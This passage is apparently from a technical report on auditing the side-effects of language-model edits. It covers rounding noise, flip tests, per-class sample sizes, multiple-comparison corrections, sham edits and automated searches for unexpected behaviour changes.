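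6. For each class, report its size and both kinds of flip.
7. Calculate intervals by resampling whole documents.
8. Correct for the number of classes tested.
9. Repeat the audit on a sham edit and on a run without the edit's special objective.
10. Let both models write freely and check what they write.

### Choosing the text and the classes

Testing an edit on text from a single source can mislead an auditor about its effect on other kinds of text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, trained small models for 200 steps with a margin term much like Brett's. After training on WikiText, the share of positions with a very small margin fell by 13 per cent on WikiText, but by only 5 per cent on maths problems and 3 per cent on code.

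As a guide to how much text to collect, *Paloma* set a target of about 100,000 tokens for each kind of text, because the variance of perplexity is inversely proportional to the sample size. It also searched for paragraphs that appeared in both the training and test text, ignoring any shorter than 13 words because they can match by chance. An auditor can run the same search on the text used for the edit.

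Saving results for every position lets the auditor see changes that don't show up as flips, and what the edited model now predicts instead of the right token. It also lets other people regroup the results. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that developers should publish results for individual test items by default, and they have built an archive of 10 million responses to show that this is feasible.

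Brett counted token frequencies in the test text, which is unreliable for rare tokens. A token that occurs once there could well average three or four occurrences in similar texts of the same size, which would put it in a different frequency group. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a tool that counts any phrase in a very large corpus. The tool sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days and 10 terabytes of disk space.

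The best corpus for measuring rarity is the model's own training text, if it is public. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used this approach, counting words instead of tokens because the models had different tokenisers. However, infini-gram searches for tokens, and *Counting Clues* (2025) warns that a capital letter or a leading space changes the tokens and therefore the count. An auditor has to add up the counts of all the variants to measure how rare a word such as "dirge" is, but should count only the token itself when measuring a token's rarity.

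The auditor needs to mark names in the raw text, by hand or with name-recognition software. The auditor can then match each token to a name by its character position, and report the loss on a name's first token separately from the loss on its later tokens. The loss on a whole name is the sum of the losses on its tokens. The auditor can also separate famous names from obscure ones by looking up whole names in the reference corpus.

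### Near-ties and rounding

Developers often run language models in bfloat16, a number format with 8 significant binary digits. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so logits of 12.01 and 12.03 both round to 12.0. The two tokens then tie, and the software picks one by an arbitrary rule. Brett found that the margins at 256,577 positions took only 223 distinct values in bfloat16. Recomputing the last layer in float32, which has 24 significant binary digits, gave 238,399 distinct values.

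Recomputing the last layer doesn't undo rounding in the earlier ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the effect of rounding by running an unchanged Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same text twice, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. Batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects how the results are rounded. The model's top-ranked token changed at 320 of 32,640 positions in bfloat16, at 45 in float16 and at none in float32. When they repeated the run with the same batch size, nothing changed.

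Larger models show a similar difference between number formats. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths and coding problems. Across batch sizes, the probability of the top token typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in bfloat16 and by less than 0.1 in float16.

Rounding noise at 1 per cent of positions can't explain Brett's results, where about 19 per cent of top choices changed. But it could easily hide the effect of a single-fact edit that changes very few predictions.

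A quick check can miss this noise. In another bfloat16 test, batch size made no difference with sequences of 512 tokens. With 384 tokens, batches of 32 left every margin unchanged, but batches of 16 changed 54 per cent of them. An auditor should therefore use the same batch size and sequence lengths for both models, and measure the noise at several other settings.

Using the same settings makes a result repeatable, but a switch between two nearly tied tokens is still weak evidence of damage. An audit can also measure how far the gap between the two tokens moved. In the test of Qwen2.5-0.5B in bfloat16, 99.9 per cent of the gaps moved by 0.375 or less when only the batch size changed. If an edit moves the right token from 0.05 ahead to 0.10 behind, rounding could explain it, but rounding almost certainly doesn't explain a move to 1.20 behind.

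Rounding can change a rare token's loss noticeably while barely changing its probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding hardly changes probabilities near 0 and has the most effect on those in the middle of the range. If rounding raises a token's logit by 0.06, a token with a probability of 0.001 gains only 0.00006 in probability, but its loss falls by 0.06 nats. At a probability of 0.5, the loss falls by only 0.03 nats. These errors go in both directions and largely average out over a class, but they make the loss on any single rare token unreliable.

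### What whole-model upgrades teach

Studies of new model versions have to deal with another kind of noise. A model that samples its answers with some randomness can get a question right once and wrong the next time. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked models 2,000 exam questions ten times each, comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. For each question, Cacioli calculated a reliable change index, borrowed from clinical psychology:

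RCI = (share right after − share right before) / S,

where S estimates how much the difference would vary if nothing had really changed. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which for the Llama models took a change of about 17 points.

The Llama upgrade raised average accuracy by 1.6 points, but about 11 per cent of questions reliably improved and 10 per cent reliably got worse. Cacioli also compared the Llama models using one greedy run each, in which the model always picks its most probable token. This comparison missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed (42 per cent). It flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those (25 per cent) had no reliable change. Cacioli's abstract describes this as falsely flagging 25 per cent of unchanged items, but those 83 questions are 25 per cent of the flagged items and only about 5 per cent of the unchanged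 ones.

Cacioli then shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes chance could produce. Qwen had 254 reliable deteriorations, below the shuffles' 95th percentile of 299. That doesn't make them noise, since Qwen's median reliable change was 90 points. The shuffling seems to have kept each question's ten answers together, which randomises the direction of a change but not its size. If 560 reliable changes went in random directions, about 280 would be deteriorations, and the 95th percentile would be almost exactly 299. So the test shows only that deteriorations weren't unusually numerous compared with improvements. The Llama counts are harder to interpret because the test's 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations don't add up to the paper's total of 426 reliable changes.

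In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran each of 900 test items 50 times on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They called a change between two versions reliable if it was at least 20 points and statistically significant after correction for many comparisons. To test for sampling noise, they also shuffled all 100 answers to each item between the two versions, and the 95th percentile of the number of reliable changes was zero.

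Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the score on an instruction-following test by 1.9 points, yet 8.3 per cent of its items reliably regressed. On hard maths problems, the score rose by 7.3 points and 6 per cent regressed. Comparing single answers was a poor way to identify these items. Xu and Wu found 202 reliable regressions across all their comparisons, but one randomly chosen answer from each model showed a right-to-wrong flip on only 87 of them. Another 88 flips were on items that had not reliably regressed.

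An audit that scores fixed text does not need repeated sampling, because the model outputs the probability of each next token directly, whereas sampling only estimates it. In Wang's terms, direct scoring removes prediction noise but leaves data noise, which varies with the documents in the test. The reliable change index is therefore no use here, nor is Xu and Wu's significance test, which needs many answers from each model to the same item.

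An auditor can adapt other parts of Xu and Wu's method by setting a minimum size of change in advance and shuffling the labels "original" and "edited" for whole documents at a time. Xu and Wu also separated items where they could rule out a 20-point change from items where the data were inconclusive. An audit needs the same distinction, because finding no significant loss in a class with only 50 positions doesn't show that the edit left it undamaged.

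### Close calls tend to get worse

Predictions that were barely right before an edit have little room to improve and can easily become wrong. This is a form of regression to the mean, and Cacioli's results show it. Among questions that Llama 3 got right at least 80 per cent of the time, 105 reliably deteriorated after the upgrade and none improved. Among those it got right at most 20 per cent of the time, 163 improved and none deteriorated. Part of this is arithmetic, since a score of 90 per cent can't rise by 17 points. But Cacioli argues that regression to the mean can't explain everything, because Llama got worse at physics and Qwen got worse at law.

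Suppose that, for each prediction, an edit is equally likely to raise or lower the correct token's lead over its closest competitor by 0.2. Half the predictions where the correct token led by 0.1 will become wrong, and half of those where it trailed by 0.1 will become right. An auditor who tested only the predictions that were right before the edit would find severe damage, even though the edit has no tendency to do harm.

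Even when an audit counts both kinds of flip, it can detect a loss that any disturbance of the same size might have caused. For example, if the original model is right at 900 of the 1,000 positions in a class, an edit that flips 2 per cent of right predictions and 2 per cent of wrong ones breaks 18 and fixes 2. The flip test gives a z of 3.6, and the model has got worse on this class. A sham edit shows how much of that loss to expect from disturbance alone.

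### Documents, many tests and the worst tokens

Flips in the same document often go together, so the auditor needs a wider margin of error than the flip test suggests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out Miller's correction for this:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) over all pairs i ≠ j in the same document.

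A token audit gives each token i a score s_i, which is +1 if the edit fixed the token, −1 if the edit broke it and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the average score. If a document's flips mostly go in one direction, the products (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) for pairs of its tokens are mostly positive, which increases the standard error of s̄.

Resampling gives a similar answer with less algebra. The auditor draws documents at random, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set, then recalculates the net flips for each class. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. If most of a loss on names came from one article in a set of 60, more than a third of the rounds would leave that article out, so the interval would be wide.

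Testing many classes also produces false alarms. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It is designed to keep false alarms to 5 per cent of reported findings, which suits long lists of individual tokens. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies either correction to every comparison, including those a user might not have reported.

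Picking out the worst tokens after looking at the results is the most extreme case of mistaking noise for damage. Suppose 2,000 tokens each have 20 predictions that flip between right and wrong after an edit, and the edit has no tendency to help or hurt any of them. By chance alone, two or three tokens will have at least 17 flips from right to wrong. On a second set of documents, those tokens would average 10 such flips out of every 20.

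An auditor can choose suspect tokens in half of the documents and test only those in the other half. In the first half, a token with 20 flips would need at least 19 breakages to pass Holm's threshold for 2,000 tests. If the auditor picked eight suspects, the strongest would need only 16 breakages in 20 flips in the second half. Brett's list of eight words, including "and" and "he", would be easy to check this way.

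### How many positions does a class need?

The number depends on the size of the loss and on how many predictions flip in either direction. Let δ be the net share of predictions lost and d the share that flip. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, a class needs about

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

positions. In Brett's λ = 0.6 run, 21,683 of 256,577 predictions flipped, so d was 0.085. For a loss of 2 points, δ is 0.02 and n is about 1,300. The table shows what happens when the task gets harder.

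| Audit | Positions needed |
|---|---|
| 2-point loss, one class, independent positions | 1,300 |
| 2-point loss, ten classes, Holm's strictest threshold | 2,500 |
| The same, with 20 positions per document and a correlation of 0.05 | 4,800 |
| 1-point loss, one class, independent positions | 5,200 |

The third row multiplies the second by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to allow for correlated flips within a document. The correlation of 0.05 is a guess, and an auditor should estimate it from a pilot. If names fill 8 per cent of the text, finding 4,800 name positions requires about 60,000 tokens. A class that fills one position in a thousand requires 4.8 million tokens.

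Pairing the results reduces the number of positions an audit needs. If each model were tested on a separate text, with accuracy near 50 per cent, the first row would need about 7,700 positions per model. The audit also needs fewer positions when the edit flips fewer predictions. If only 3 per cent flip, about 460 positions are enough to detect a 2-point loss.

Small tests can miss real damage. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty first compared their margin training with ordinary fine-tuning on 160 maths questions and found no loss of accuracy. On the full set of 1,319 questions, accuracy was 2.9 points lower with margin training (p = 0.023 on the paired flip test).

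### Sham edits and missing ingredients

Anand used the simplest sham edit, random noise of the same size as the real edit. Anand also tried a more demanding one that ran the real editing procedure but trained each edit towards the answer to a different fact. With an aggressive LoRA setting and 100 edits, these scrambled edits reduced the spread of the model's preferences between remembered and alternative answers as much as the real edits did. Anand concluded that fine-tuning in general caused the effect and left that setting out of the main results.

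A sham edit is informative only if the model still works afterwards. At 1,000 edits, the scrambled facts broke the model. On Mistral-7B, the aggressive LoRA edits were so destructive that random noise of the same size also broke the model, which made the comparison uninformative.

An audit also needs a run without the edit's special objective. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that ordinary fine-tuning, with no margin term, reduced batch-related flips by 22 per cent and perplexity by 26 per cent. They therefore compared margin training with ordinary fine-tuning, because comparing it with the untouched model would have attributed to the margin term gains it didn't cause. Brett's study has no such comparison.

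An auditor has to repeat the edit to measure how much the results vary from one run to the next, because resampling documents doesn't capture that variation. MEMIT calculates its update directly and returns the same weights whatever the random seed, so Anand shuffled the order of the edits instead of changing the seed.

### Testing what the model writes

Teacher forcing stops mistakes from building up, so it can make a damaged model look better than it is. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core test for this reason. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method it tested scored lower when the model had to continue from its own words, and that the weakest methods dropped most. But when *KLOD* (2026) checked 500 cases with free generation after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, it reached the same main conclusions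 as with standard scoring.

Some damage appears mainly in longer answers. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, cut the number of experts in a version of Qwen3-30B by a quarter, either by deleting some or by merging them. Experts are sub-networks, and the model routes each token through only a few of them. The two methods scored within a point of each other on academic benchmarks. But on two commercial writing tasks, the model kept 93.6 per cent of its score after deletion and only 62.5 per cent after merging. In the marketing email task, about nine-tenths or more of each significant loss came from failures such as invalid formatting and text that never stopped.

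For a targeted edit, the auditor can write prompts whose answers require tokens from the classes that got worse. If the model samples its answers, this brings back the noise that Cacioli and Xu and Wu dealt with, so the auditor needs to run each prompt several times.

### Finding damage in an unknown class

An audit by class can miss damage that nobody thought to look for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. The method groups similar prompts and collects answers from the original and edited models. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and describes how the two models differ. Another then scores how well new answers fit that description. These answers are to prompts the first language model did not see, and they carry no label showing which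 model wrote them. The method keeps the description only if the scores separate the original and edited models better than chance, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

Pope and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B after ten edits with ROME. Of 50 descriptions drawn from prompts about people and social groups, an average of 37 survived. The edited model often drifted towards the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One edit had changed a fact about Tirana, the capital of Albania, so some of this was probably spillover from that edit. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change.

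The search found much less after a model had unlearned Harry Potter. None of 135 descriptions survived on prompts about personality and values, but about 10 of 50 did on prompts about people and social groups. On those prompts, the model gave vaguer and less accurate answers. The difference was small, since ranking one answer from each model by score would give the right order about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

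The results depend on the prompts, and a description that passes testing shows only that two models differ, not that one is worse. Pope and colleagues compared the edited models only with their originals, so a sham edit might have produced some of the same differences. The method is most useful for suggesting what to test next. After the ROME edits, for example, an auditor could treat the names of entertainers and politicians as separate classes and count the flips in each on new text. Each description cost about nine cents to generate and test.
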